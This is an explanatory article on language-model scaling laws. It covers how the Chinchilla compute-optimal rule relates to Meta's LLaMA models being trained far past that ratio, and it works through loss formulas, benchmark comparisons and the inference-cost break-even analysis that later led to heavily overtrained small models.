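# LLaMA (2023) and the training of small language models far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal token count

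## The Chinchilla rule and what it optimises

LLaMA is a family of language models that Meta released in February 2023. Its smallest member has 6.7 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on one trillion tokens of text. The best-known rule of thumb at the time, which researchers at Google's DeepMind published in 2022, gave about 134 billion tokens for a model of that size. The rule is named after Chinchilla, the model they trained to test it.

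LLaMA is consistent with the Chinchilla rule. DeepMind asked how to get the best model out of a fixed training budget, while Meta wanted a good model that would take little compute to run after training. The formula behind the rule predicts that a model of LLaMA's size will keep improving well past 134 billion tokens.

### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and researchers measure training text in tokens. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size.

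Training starts from random parameters. At each position in the text, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, averaged over the text. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2.1 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 12 per cent for the right token. In the experiments below, the models were mostly trained on each piece of text only once, so the training loss is also a fair estimate of the loss on new text.

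Researchers measure the cost of training in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations. Processing one token takes about two per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. For D training tokens the total is therefore

C ≈ 6ND

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) introduced the Chinchilla rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Their detailed count of the operations of a 6.8-billion-parameter model was within 1 per cent of this approximation.

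The learning rate is the size of each adjustment. It usually rises during a short warm-up and then falls towards the end of the run. This planned fall, called learning-rate decay, lowers the final loss. Hoffmann and colleagues cut the rate to a tenth of its peak along a cosine curve. They found that the loss is noticeably worse if the curve is more than about 25 per cent longer than the run, which leaves the rate still high when training stops. A model's loss halfway through a long run is therefore higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there.

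### Four hundred runs and a fixed budget

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice with models such as GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher, which had 280 billion. Both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

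Hoffmann and colleagues revisited the question of which model size reaches the lowest loss for a given number of FLOPs. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

In the most direct of the Chinchilla paper's three methods, the researchers fixed nine training budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. At each budget they trained models of many sizes and gave each one just enough tokens to use up the budget, so a model twice as large got half the text. The final losses at each budget form a U-shaped curve when plotted against model size. The smallest models are too small to make good use of so much text, and the largest get too little text for their size. The lowest point on the curve is the compute-optimal size for that budget. In a second method, they trained each model size for four different durations and found the run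 with the lowest loss at every level of compute. In a third, they fitted a formula to all the final losses.

In all three methods, the best model size grew roughly as the square root of the compute budget (the exponents were 0.49, 0.50 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73). Since C ≈ 6ND, the best number of tokens must grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute should go into a model about three times larger, trained on about three times as much text. The second method projects that a 1-billion-parameter model is compute-optimal at 20.2 billion tokens, a 10-billion one at 205 billion and a 67-billion one at 1.5 trillion. These are ratios of 20 to 22 tokens per parameter, which the rule of thumb rounds to 20.

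The usual measure of how long a model trained for its size is now the number of training tokens per parameter. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) lists Gopher at about 1 token per parameter, GPT-3 at 1.7, Chinchilla at 20 and the smallest LLaMA at about 143 (rounding its size up to 7 billion parameters). Training a model beyond the compute-optimal ratio is called overtraining. The term is easily confused with overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and does worse on new text.

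Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had reached a different result because they used one long learning-rate decay schedule for every run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this with more than 900 runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* and found other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had left the final layer out of their compute count, used a warm-up too long for small models, and kept the same optimiser settings at every size. Fitting the decay to each run lowered the loss substantially but hardly changed the optimal model size. With the three faults corrected and no decay, the best ratio was between 11 and 22 tokens per parameter on one dataset and between 14 and 16 on another.

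### Chinchilla against Gopher

All the runs in the study were far smaller than Gopher, so Hoffmann and colleagues extrapolated from them to estimate the best model size for Gopher's compute budget. Their three methods gave estimates between 40 and 70 billion parameters. They chose the upper end and trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text, with about the same compute.

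Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every subset of the Pile, a collection of about 19 kinds of writing, including patents and film subtitles. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it answered 67.6 per cent correctly against Gopher's 60.0, and did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On 62 tasks from the BIG-bench collection, it averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4.

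Some of Chinchilla's lead may not be due to the new ratio. It was trained on four times as much text, so it was more likely to have seen some of the test passages in training, and Hoffmann and colleagues warn about this for the text-prediction results. They also switched to a newer optimiser, AdamW, which lowered the loss by itself in trials on smaller models. The comparison also rests on two runs, the only comparable ones they had at that scale. A smaller experiment controls better for such differences. At 10^21 FLOPs, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the size their own method favoured, and a 4.74-billion-parameter model, close to the size implied by Kaplan and colleagues' results. Both had the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller model reached a lower loss.

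### The loss formula

The formula from the third method gives the final loss for any combination of size and tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and it remains no matter how long the model trains. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after D tokens. Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to the results of finished runs.

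The compute-optimal split follows from the loss formula and C ≈ 6ND. Increasing parameters by one per cent takes the same extra compute as increasing tokens by one per cent, so the split is optimal when either increase would lower the loss by the same amount, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. If α and β are nearly equal, N and D grow together as the compute budget increases, and the ratio D/N stays almost constant.

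The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28) imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, because their fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them and so stopped before reaching the best fit. They also rounded the constants for print, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone raises the token penalty by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

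Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found both faults. They had no access to the original results, so they recovered 245 data points from a published chart, reading each loss from the colour of its dot. They then refitted the formula to 240 of those points. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. These give about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself.

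Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts can be interpreted in three ways, which differ by up to 15 per cent, but that the best ratio stays near 20 tokens per parameter under each. Tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, differ in how much text they put in each token, and *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that the best number of tokens per parameter changes with the tokenizer while the best number of bytes per parameter stays close to constant. The ratio is much less certain when extrapolated to large budgets, and for 10^26 FLOPs and above, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow it to between 4 and 40. A ratio of 20 is still reasonable for a model the size of the smallest LLaMA, because its compute-optimal budget is only about twice the largest in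 the nine-budget experiment.

### A 6.7-billion-parameter model past the optimum

With the corrected constants, the formula gives these losses for a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on the rule's 134 billion tokens and on one trillion. The last row is for a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute as the trillion-token run.

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs | Size penalty | Token penalty | Predicted loss |
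|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | 134 billion | 20 | 5.4 × 10^21 | 0.184 | 0.177 | 2.179 |
| 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.184 | 0.085 | 2.087 |
| 18.5 billion | 363 billion | 20 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 0.130 | 0.123 | 2.070 |

The loss falls from about 2.18 in the first row to about 2.09 in the second. Each doubling of the training text removes about 22 per cent of the remaining token penalty, both before and after the optimum of 134 billion tokens. The loss therefore keeps falling towards a floor of 2.002, the sum of E and the size penalty.

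Beyond the optimal token count, extra compute lowers the predicted loss more if it goes to parameters than if it goes to text. At 134 billion tokens the two are almost equal, with one per cent more text lowering the loss by 0.00065 and one per cent more parameters by 0.00064. At one trillion tokens, the extra text lowers it by only 0.00031, while the extra parameters still lower it by 0.00064. A developer who cares only about the loss at the end of training should have switched to a larger model long before that point. By the formula, an 18.5-billion-parameter model would have reached a loss of 2.070 with the same compute, and the smaller model would need about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 80 per cent more compute, to match it. That developer has no reason to choose the second row, but one who expects to run the model heavily after training may have, since the smaller model costs less each time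 it is used.

These predictions are not accurate to three decimal places. The formula adds the two penalties separately, so a given increase in text brings the same gain to a small model as to a large one. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the losses of 404 runs from another group's earlier study and found that this is only approximately true, because enlarging the model and the text together helps more than the sum of the two separate gains. The formula fitted well in the middle of the range but missed by several per cent where size and tokens were most out of balance. By comparison, the whole predicted fall from 2.179 to 2.087 is only about 4 per cent, and the gap between the last two rows is under 1 per cent. The direction of the change is much more reliable than its size, because more tokens still always lower the loss in the corrected formula that Videau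 and colleagues propose.

The trillion-token figure is also an extrapolation. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that the formula has no upper limit on tokens, but the runs used to fit it stayed below roughly 100 tokens per parameter. When they fitted the same kind of formula only to their own runs at ordinary ratios, it overestimated the benefit of additional text at extreme ratios. If the same bias holds here, a real 6.7-billion-parameter model would gain somewhat less than 0.09 between 134 billion and one trillion tokens.

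## What the LLaMA training runs showed

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models that share one design and differ mainly in size and length of training. Each model is named for its rounded parameter count.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training FLOPs (6ND) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 82,432 |
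| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 135,168 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 530,432 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 1,022,362 |

The largest LLaMA model matches the Chinchilla rule almost exactly, because it is close to Chinchilla in size and was trained on the same number of tokens. LLaMA-33B was trained on about twice the compute-optimal number of tokens per parameter, LLaMA-13B on almost four times and LLaMA-7B on more than seven times. Most of the paper's best scores therefore come from a model trained near the compute-optimal ratio, and the paper's evidence on heavy overtraining comes from the two smallest models.

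A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, in this case an Nvidia A100. The LLaMA-65B run took about 21 days on 2,048 A100s. On the same processors, the LLaMA-7B run would have taken less than two days.

### Public text, mostly read once

Touvron and colleagues used only publicly available text, so that others could release and study models like theirs. Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, supplied 67 per cent of the training tokens, and C4, a differently filtered collection from the same archive, supplied 15 per cent. Wikipedia articles, books and program code from GitHub made up 4.5 per cent each, scientific papers 2.5 per cent and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange 2 per cent. The researchers removed non-English pages and duplicate lines from the Common Crawl portion. They also trained a classifier to recognise pages like those Wikipedia cites as references, and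 discarded the rest.

The 1.4-trillion-token runs used most of the training text about once, and Wikipedia and the books a little more than twice. The trillion-token runs, including LLaMA-7B's, sampled the sources in the same proportions, so they made fewer than two passes over even Wikipedia and the books. LLaMA-7B was therefore trained mostly on new text until the end, so its training loss can be used to estimate its loss on unseen text.

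Training updated the weights of all four models once every four million tokens, or about 250,000 times for LLaMA-7B. The learning rate rose over the first 2,000 updates, then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run.

### Loss and benchmark scores during training

The paper's first chart plots training loss against tokens for each of the four models. At any token count, the larger models have lower loss, and all four curves are still falling when training ends. These losses can't be compared with those the Chinchilla formula predicts, because DeepMind fitted the formula's constants using its own text and tokenizer.

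The blog post *Chinchilla's Death*, from July 2023, describes loss curves that drop steeply, then decline in a long, nearly straight line, then flatten slightly at the very end. The straight stretch looks like steady learning with no sign of a limit, probably because the learning rate was falling throughout it, which lowered the loss on top of what the new text contributed. For a finished 6.7-billion-parameter model, the Chinchilla formula predicts that an extra token helps less than half as much at one trillion tokens as at 500 billion. The blog post attributes the final flattening to the learning rate schedule, since a cosine curve levels off at its end.

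The same post replots the losses against GPU-hours and argues that small models, after falling behind larger ones, eventually overtake them again, which would mean the Chinchilla rule is wrong about training efficiency. The chart is poor evidence for this because it compares runs at different stages of their learning-rate schedules. In the GPU-hours that LLaMA-13B took to finish, LLaMA-33B completed only a quarter of its run, and its learning rate was still at about 86 per cent of the peak. In the GPU-hours that LLaMA-33B took to finish, LLaMA-65B got about halfway through its run. In each pair, only the smaller model had the benefit of the full learning-rate decay.

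Touvron and colleagues also tested the models at intervals during training on several question-answering and common-sense benchmarks. On most of them, scores rose steadily as the model's perplexity (the exponential of the loss) fell. This matters because a lower loss is of little use unless the model also gets better at tasks.

Touvron and colleagues found that scores on most benchmarks improved steadily as training loss fell, with two exceptions. On SIQA, a set of questions about social situations, scores fluctuated so much during training that they suspect the benchmark is unreliable. The final scores also differ little between models, from 48.9 per cent for LLaMA-7B to 52.3 per cent for LLaMA-65B. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, LLaMA-33B and LLaMA-65B scored about the same throughout training even though their losses differed.

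### Comparisons with larger models

The table gives some of the final results as percentages. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks. In HellaSwag, the model must pick the right continuation of a short scene. NaturalQuestions contains factual questions that people typed into a search engine. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

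| Benchmark | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3 175B | Chinchilla 70B | PaLM 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 76.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 83.7 | 88.0 |
| PIQA | 79.8 | 80.1 | 82.8 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 82.3 |
| HellaSwag | 76.1 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 78.9 | 80.8 | 83.4 |
| WinoGrande | 70.1 | 73.0 | 77.0 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 81.1 |
| NaturalQuestions (no examples given) | 16.8 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 14.6 | 16.6 | 21.2 |
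| MMLU | 35.1 | 46.9 | 63.4 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 69.3 |

LLaMA-13B's lead over GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, drew more attention than any other result. LLaMA-13B scored higher on five of the seven common-sense benchmarks that have a GPT-3 score, and about one point lower on the other two. It also did better in reading comprehension and on MMLU. By the 6ND approximation, its training took a quarter of GPT-3's compute.

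GPT-3 is a weak baseline for testing the effect of training length, however, because it was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Its training text was also different. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, lists 16 per cent books and no separate collection of code. LLaMA also has three later changes to the network, which other groups had introduced to make training more stable or to improve results.

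With the corrected constants, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 2.05 for LLaMA-13B's size and token count and 2.01 for GPT-3's, so GPT-3 should have come out slightly ahead if the two had shared the same data and design. This suggests that LLaMA-13B owes part of its lead to better data and design. It is only an indication, because the formula is least reliable for models trained on as little text for their size as GPT-3.

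Chinchilla and LLaMA-65B are a closer match, since they are nearly the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. LLaMA-65B scores higher on all five common-sense benchmarks that both papers report. Touvron and colleagues write that BoolQ is an exception, but their table shows LLaMA-65B ahead there too. LLaMA-65B also leads by 68.2 to 55.4 on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, with no examples in the prompt, but it trails by about four points on MMLU. These gaps must come from something other than the ratio of tokens to parameters, such as the data, the design or the way each group ran the tests. Gaps of a few points between LLaMA and GPT-3 could have the same causes. LLaMA-65B scores higher than PaLM on all the common-sense benchmarks except BoolQ and WinoGrande.

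Touvron and colleagues suggest that LLaMA's weaker MMLU results come from a shortage of books and academic papers. They used 177 gigabytes of these, while the rival models had up to two terabytes of books. Books made up 30 per cent of Chinchilla's training text, or about 420 billion tokens, compared with about 63 billion for LLaMA-65B. Nobody tested this explanation by changing the mix of training text. In a single experiment, brief further training on instructions raised LLaMA-65B's MMLU score from 63.4 to 68.9, which suggests that the shortage of books was not the only reason.

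Model size mattered much more on MMLU than on other benchmarks. LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B were trained on the same number of tokens from the same data mix, with the same learning rate, but LLaMA-13B scored 12 points higher on MMLU, three points higher on HellaSwag and less than one point higher on PIQA. LLaMA-7B scored 35.1 per cent on MMLU, where random guessing gives 25 per cent, and was well below GPT-3. Training on a trillion tokens made LLaMA-7B competitive with much larger models on common-sense and reading tests, but not on exam questions.

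Differences in how groups run a benchmark can change a score by as much as some of these leads. Touvron and colleagues took the other models' scores from their developers' papers. They report 76.1 per cent for LLaMA-7B on HellaSwag, but two other groups got 75 and 73 with the same model. In one of those groups, OpenLM Research's *OpenLLaMA* project, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu also repeated the LLaMA-7B recipe on a public reconstruction of its training data. Their model averaged 0.55 over a set of tasks, against 0.53 for the original, so the recipe does not depend on Meta's exact training text.

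Test questions may also have been in the training data. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-3's training data for test questions. A bug left some in place, but the researchers measured the effect and marked or withheld the scores they considered inflated. Touvron and colleagues report no comparable check. Geng and Liu dropped two tasks on which their model did suspiciously well, because they suspected that the reconstructed data contained the answers.

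### The case for longer training

In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues argue that the Chinchilla rule leaves out the compute used to answer users. For a given level of performance, they write, "the preferred model is not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference". A large model may reach that level with less training compute, but a smaller one trained for longer "will ultimately be cheaper at inference". As evidence that small models can keep improving long enough to reach it, they report that a 7B model "continues to improve even after 1T tokens", whereas the Chinchilla-optimal count for a 10-billion-parameter model is about 200 billion.

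Meta's release announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), also argues that small models are more accessible to researchers without large data centres, because testing new ideas on them takes less computing power and they are easier to retrain for a particular use. LLaMA-13B could run on a single GPU. At first Meta licensed the models only for noncommercial research and approved applicants one by one.

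The LLaMA-7B run ended at one trillion tokens, so the claim that the model keeps improving after that point is based on the slope at the end of its training curve. That slope makes further improvement very likely, and the Chinchilla formula also predicts it, but the paper doesn't measure how much a longer run would gain.

A separate project came closer to measuring it. LAION's *Introducing OpenLM* (2023) describes a 7-billion-parameter model with nearly the same design as LLaMA, trained on a different collection of text. Its average score on 11 tasks was 0.57 at 275 billion tokens, 0.60 at one trillion and 0.61 at 1.25 trillion. Several individual scores rose and fell along the way, and the last gain is small enough to be partly noise. The run was 78 per cent complete at that point, and the model still averaged less than LLaMA-7B, which scored 0.64 on the same tests. The results suggest that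 the model kept improving past a trillion tokens, but slowly.

Touvron and colleagues did not train a 7B model to completion on the compute-optimal number of tokens, about 140 billion. When LLaMA-7B had read that many, its learning rate was still at about 96 per cent of the peak, so its loss was higher than a finished short run would have reached. Estimating the benefit of the additional 860 billion tokens from the long run's loss curve therefore overstates it.

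*Chinchilla's Death* notes a similar effect in Llama 2 7B, which had a longer learning-rate schedule than LLaMA-7B. At one trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B had a higher loss than LLaMA-7B, whose learning rate had finished decaying by then. Meta had also doubled the context length for Llama 2, so the schedule may not be the only cause.

The learning-rate schedule may also have held LLaMA-7B back. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) compared schedules like LLaMA's, which lower the rate to a tenth of its peak, with a straight-line decay to zero. With decay to zero, a 610-million-parameter model reached a lower loss at 80 tokens per parameter than it did at 200 with decay to a tenth. The advantage grew with the number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues had found little difference between the two end points, with a slight edge for stopping at a tenth, but Bergsma and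 colleagues tuned the peak rate for each schedule and trained some models for much longer relative to their size. Their largest model had 1.7 billion parameters, so applying the result to a 7B model is an extrapolation. If it holds, decay to zero could have made LLaMA-7B better with the same trillion tokens, or equally good with fewer.

The LLaMA paper's tables include two 62-billion-parameter versions of Google's PaLM that differ mainly in training length. The longer training raised the MMLU score from 55.1 to 62.8 per cent and the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt from 15.9 to 23.7 per cent, and left the WinoGrande score unchanged at 77.0. But a model of that size needs about 1.2 trillion tokens just to reach the compute-optimal ratio, so the pair is little help in judging the effect of training a small model far beyond that ratio.

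The LLaMA paper does not compare models trained with equal compute, so it does not show how much performance Meta gave up by keeping the model small. Geng and Liu's OpenLLaMA models allow a rough comparison. At 600 billion tokens, their 13B model had used about 16 per cent more compute than their finished 7B model, and it averaged 0.56 against 0.55. The larger model was thus level or slightly ahead partway through its training, as one would expect from the Chinchilla rule.

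Touvron and colleagues give no numbers to support their argument about inference. They report the GPU-hours, electricity and carbon emissions of training, but no such figures for generating an answer with any of the four models. They also do not estimate how many answers a small model would have to produce before its savings at inference offset the extra training.

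## Why a smaller model trained for longer can cost less, and who adopted the practice

Meta's case for small models depends on how much extra compute the longer training takes and how much use it takes to repay it. Sardana and colleagues worked this out in general form. They hold the loss fixed and look for the model size N and the number of training tokens D that minimise

lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NT

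where T is the number of tokens the finished model will process for its users, prompts and answers together. Serving a token takes only 2 FLOPs per parameter, since the parameters no longer change. DeepMind had fixed the compute and looked for the lowest loss. If nobody ever uses the model, T is zero and the two problems have the same solution.

### Adding the cost of use

With use included, the cheapest model for a given loss satisfies

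αA/N^α = (1 + T/3D) × βB/D^β

This is the Chinchilla condition with one extra factor. T/3D is the serving compute divided by the training compute. Cutting the parameters by one per cent reduces both training and serving compute by one per cent, while cutting the text by one per cent reduces only training compute. If serving will take as much compute as training, the cut in parameters saves twice as much, so shrinking the model and training it for longer lowers total compute at the same loss until a one per cent change in size affects the loss twice as much as a one per cent change in text. The equations have no general algebraic solution for N and D, so Sardana and colleagues solve them numerically.

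They give two main examples, which the table splits into training and serving. In each pair the two models have the same predicted loss.

| Model | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | Served tokens | Serving FLOPs | Total FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, Chinchilla-style | 0.58 trillion | 4.5 × 10^22 | 2 trillion | 5.2 × 10^22 | 9.7 × 10^22 |
| 7B, trained for longer | 1.2 trillion | 5.2 × 10^22 | 2 trillion | 2.8 × 10^22 | 8.0 × 10^22 |
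| 30B, Chinchilla-style | 1.6 trillion | 2.8 × 10^23 | 10 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 8.8 × 10^23 |
| 13.6B, trained for longer | 4.4 trillion | 3.6 × 10^23 | 10 trillion | 2.7 × 10^23 | 6.3 × 10^23 |

The 7B model saves 17 per cent of the total, and the 13.6B model saves 28 per cent. The saving almost disappears when a model gets little use. If a model needs to be as good as a Chinchilla-style 7B but will serve only 200 billion tokens, the best choice is a 5.4B model, which saves 2.6 per cent.

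Sardana and colleagues used constants close to those Hoffmann and colleagues first published, so their "Chinchilla-style" models have 44 to 52 tokens per parameter instead of 20. With the corrected constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a compute-optimal 13B model needs only about 260 billion training tokens. Replacing it with a 7B model of equal loss then saves about 28 per cent at two trillion served tokens, because serving makes up a larger share of the total.

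The method assumes that a developer knows the demand before training starts, and that models with equal loss attract equal demand regardless of size. Sardana and colleagues concede that a smaller model may attract more use because it answers faster. Each answer would still cost less, but the total cost might not fall.

Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, argue that the method is impractical because developers must estimate lifetime demand. They propose that developers instead set limits on model size, amount of training text and response time, then look for the lowest loss within those limits. They also show that models with the same number of parameters can differ by a factor of 3.5 in response time, mainly because a network must compute its layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one.

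The objection about demand is weaker against a break-even calculation, because a developer only has to judge whether use will exceed a threshold.

### The break-even point for LLaMA-7B

By the corrected formula, the cheapest model to train to LLaMA-7B's predicted loss of 2.087 has about 15.4 billion parameters and 305 billion tokens.

| | LLaMA-7B | Compute-optimal model of equal loss |
|---|---|---|
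| Parameters | 6.7 billion | 15.4 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 305 billion |
| Training FLOPs | 4.02 × 10^22 | 2.81 × 10^22 |
| FLOPs per served token | 1.34 × 10^10 | 3.07 × 10^10 |

Training LLaMA-7B took about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 43 per cent, more than necessary. Serving the smaller model saves 1.73 × 10^10 FLOPs per token, which offsets the extra training compute after about 0.7 trillion tokens. A service handling a billion tokens a day would take almost two years to reach that total, and one handling ten billion a day would take about ten weeks.

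Past the break-even point, LLaMA-7B needs less lifetime compute than the compute-optimal model, but another model with the same loss may need even less. By the condition above, LLaMA-7B needs the least lifetime compute of all models with its loss if it serves about 3.2 trillion tokens. At that level of use, it needs about a third less than the 15.4B model.

An earlier estimate, Harm de Vries's *Go smol or go home* (2023), put LLaMA-7B's extra training compute at only about 12 per cent. De Vries used slightly adjusted versions of the original Chinchilla constants, which give a compute-optimal ratio of about 44 tokens per parameter for LLaMA-7B's budget, so the model appears to be only about three times past the optimum instead of seven. The break-even point, at about 0.44 trillion served tokens, changes less than the extra training compute. This is because his constants also give a smaller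 compute-optimal model of equal loss, with 11.7 billion parameters, so each served token saves less compute.

De Vries also calculated how the extra training compute rises as the model shrinks, and the blog Educating Silicon repeated the calculation in 2024 with the corrected constants. In percentage terms, the relationship is the same at every training budget.

| Size relative to the compute-optimal model | Extra training compute, original constants | Extra training compute, corrected constants |
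|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.8% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 100% | 166% |
| 25% | 188% | 362% |

A modest reduction in model size takes little extra training compute under either set of constants, while a drastic one takes a great deal. As the model shrinks, its size penalty takes up more of the permitted loss and leaves less room for the token penalty. With the corrected constants, a model below about 15 per cent of the compute-optimal size can't reach the same loss on any amount of text. De Vries calls the region around 30 per cent the "critical model size", a zone of sharply diminishing returns. He also cautions that models with equal loss may not have equal abilities, in which case the smaller model would be a cheaper but imperfect substitute.

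### FLOPs and money

The break-even point is much lower in money than in FLOPs because each FLOP costs more during generation than during training. A processor typically achieves 40 to 60 per cent of its peak speed during training. When it generates an answer, it produces tokens one by one and spends most of its time reading parameters from memory, so with few simultaneous requests it may achieve only about 1 per cent.

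Sardana and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis in dollars. They assumed 50 per cent utilisation for training and for reading prompts, 1 per cent for generating answers, and 2023 rental prices for A100 processors. An average request had 70 tokens of prompt and 215 of answer. A Chinchilla-style 70B model that serves two trillion tokens takes only 1.3 per cent more FLOPs than the model of equal loss that needs the fewest, but it costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest such model.

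On the same assumptions, LLaMA-7B's extra training costs about $32,000 and pays for itself after about 175 million requests, or 50 billion tokens. That is about a fourteenth of the break-even point measured in FLOPs. But the 1 per cent figure is at the low end. A busy service can use its processors better by handling many requests together, which would put its break-even point between 50 and 700 billion tokens.

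### Repeated sampling

The calculation so far assumes that the model answers each request once. Some systems generate many answers to the same question and keep the best, which multiplies the compute needed for inference and gives small models another advantage. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the Chinchilla formula to this case with "Train-to-Test scaling laws".

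They set two limits, one on training compute (6ND) and one on inference compute (2Nk), where k is the number of answers the model samples for each question. A model half the size can thus make twice as many attempts. The measure of success is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, this is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 75 per cent chance of getting at least one right answer in 27 attempts. The gain over a whole test is smaller than one would calculate from the average chance per attempt, because some questions are so hard for the model that extra attempts hardly help.

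Roberts and colleagues predict performance in two ways. One adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla loss formula, so that the loss falls as the number of attempts, k, rises. The other predicts pass@k directly and accounts for differences in difficulty between questions. They fitted both to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both methods, the best model at every training budget is smaller and trained for longer than it would be under the Chinchilla rule.

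To test the predictions, they trained 21 heavily overtrained models and compared the best of them with the best Chinchilla-style models at equal training and inference budgets. The largest gap on an established benchmark was on LAMBADA, in which a model must supply the last word of a passage. A 37-million-parameter model trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter scored 49.9 per cent, while a 455-million-parameter model trained on about 21 tokens per parameter scored 27.3 per cent. The inference budget allowed the smaller model about 27 attempts per question and the larger one about two.

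The overtrained models scored higher than the Chinchilla-style models on all eight tasks, but some of the scores were close to zero. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the overtrained model scored 0.14 per cent and the Chinchilla-style model 0.07. The advantage remained after Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models by training them briefly on examples of the task. On SciQ, another set of science questions, the best overtrained model then scored 66.8 per cent and the best Chinchilla-style model 57.6. Fine-tuning somewhat reduced the optimal amount of overtraining.

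These results apply directly only to tasks where something can identify the right answer. Pass@27 counts a question as solved if at least one of 27 answers is right, but a user needs to be given that answer. A programmer can test each candidate program, but a person asking an open question usually has no such check, and a majority vote or a second model will sometimes pick a wrong answer. All the models also had fewer than one billion parameters, so the advice for large models is an extrapolation.

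### From Llama 2 to the small models of 2026

Commercial demand gave developers a strong reason to overtrain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, interest in AI surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and providers faced far more inference demand than they had probably expected. When serving takes up much of the budget, it makes sense to use additional training compute on more text instead of more parameters. Meta did this with Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as Llama 2 70B but was trained on more text.

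The increase in training length is clearest among small models. The table uses rounded parameter counts and compares each model's ratio of training tokens to parameters with the rule of 20.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 14 |
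| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,900 | 94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 9 billion | 8 trillion | 890 | 44 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 2024 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | 320 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Nanbeige4-3B | 2025 | 3 billion | 23 trillion | 7,700 | 380 |
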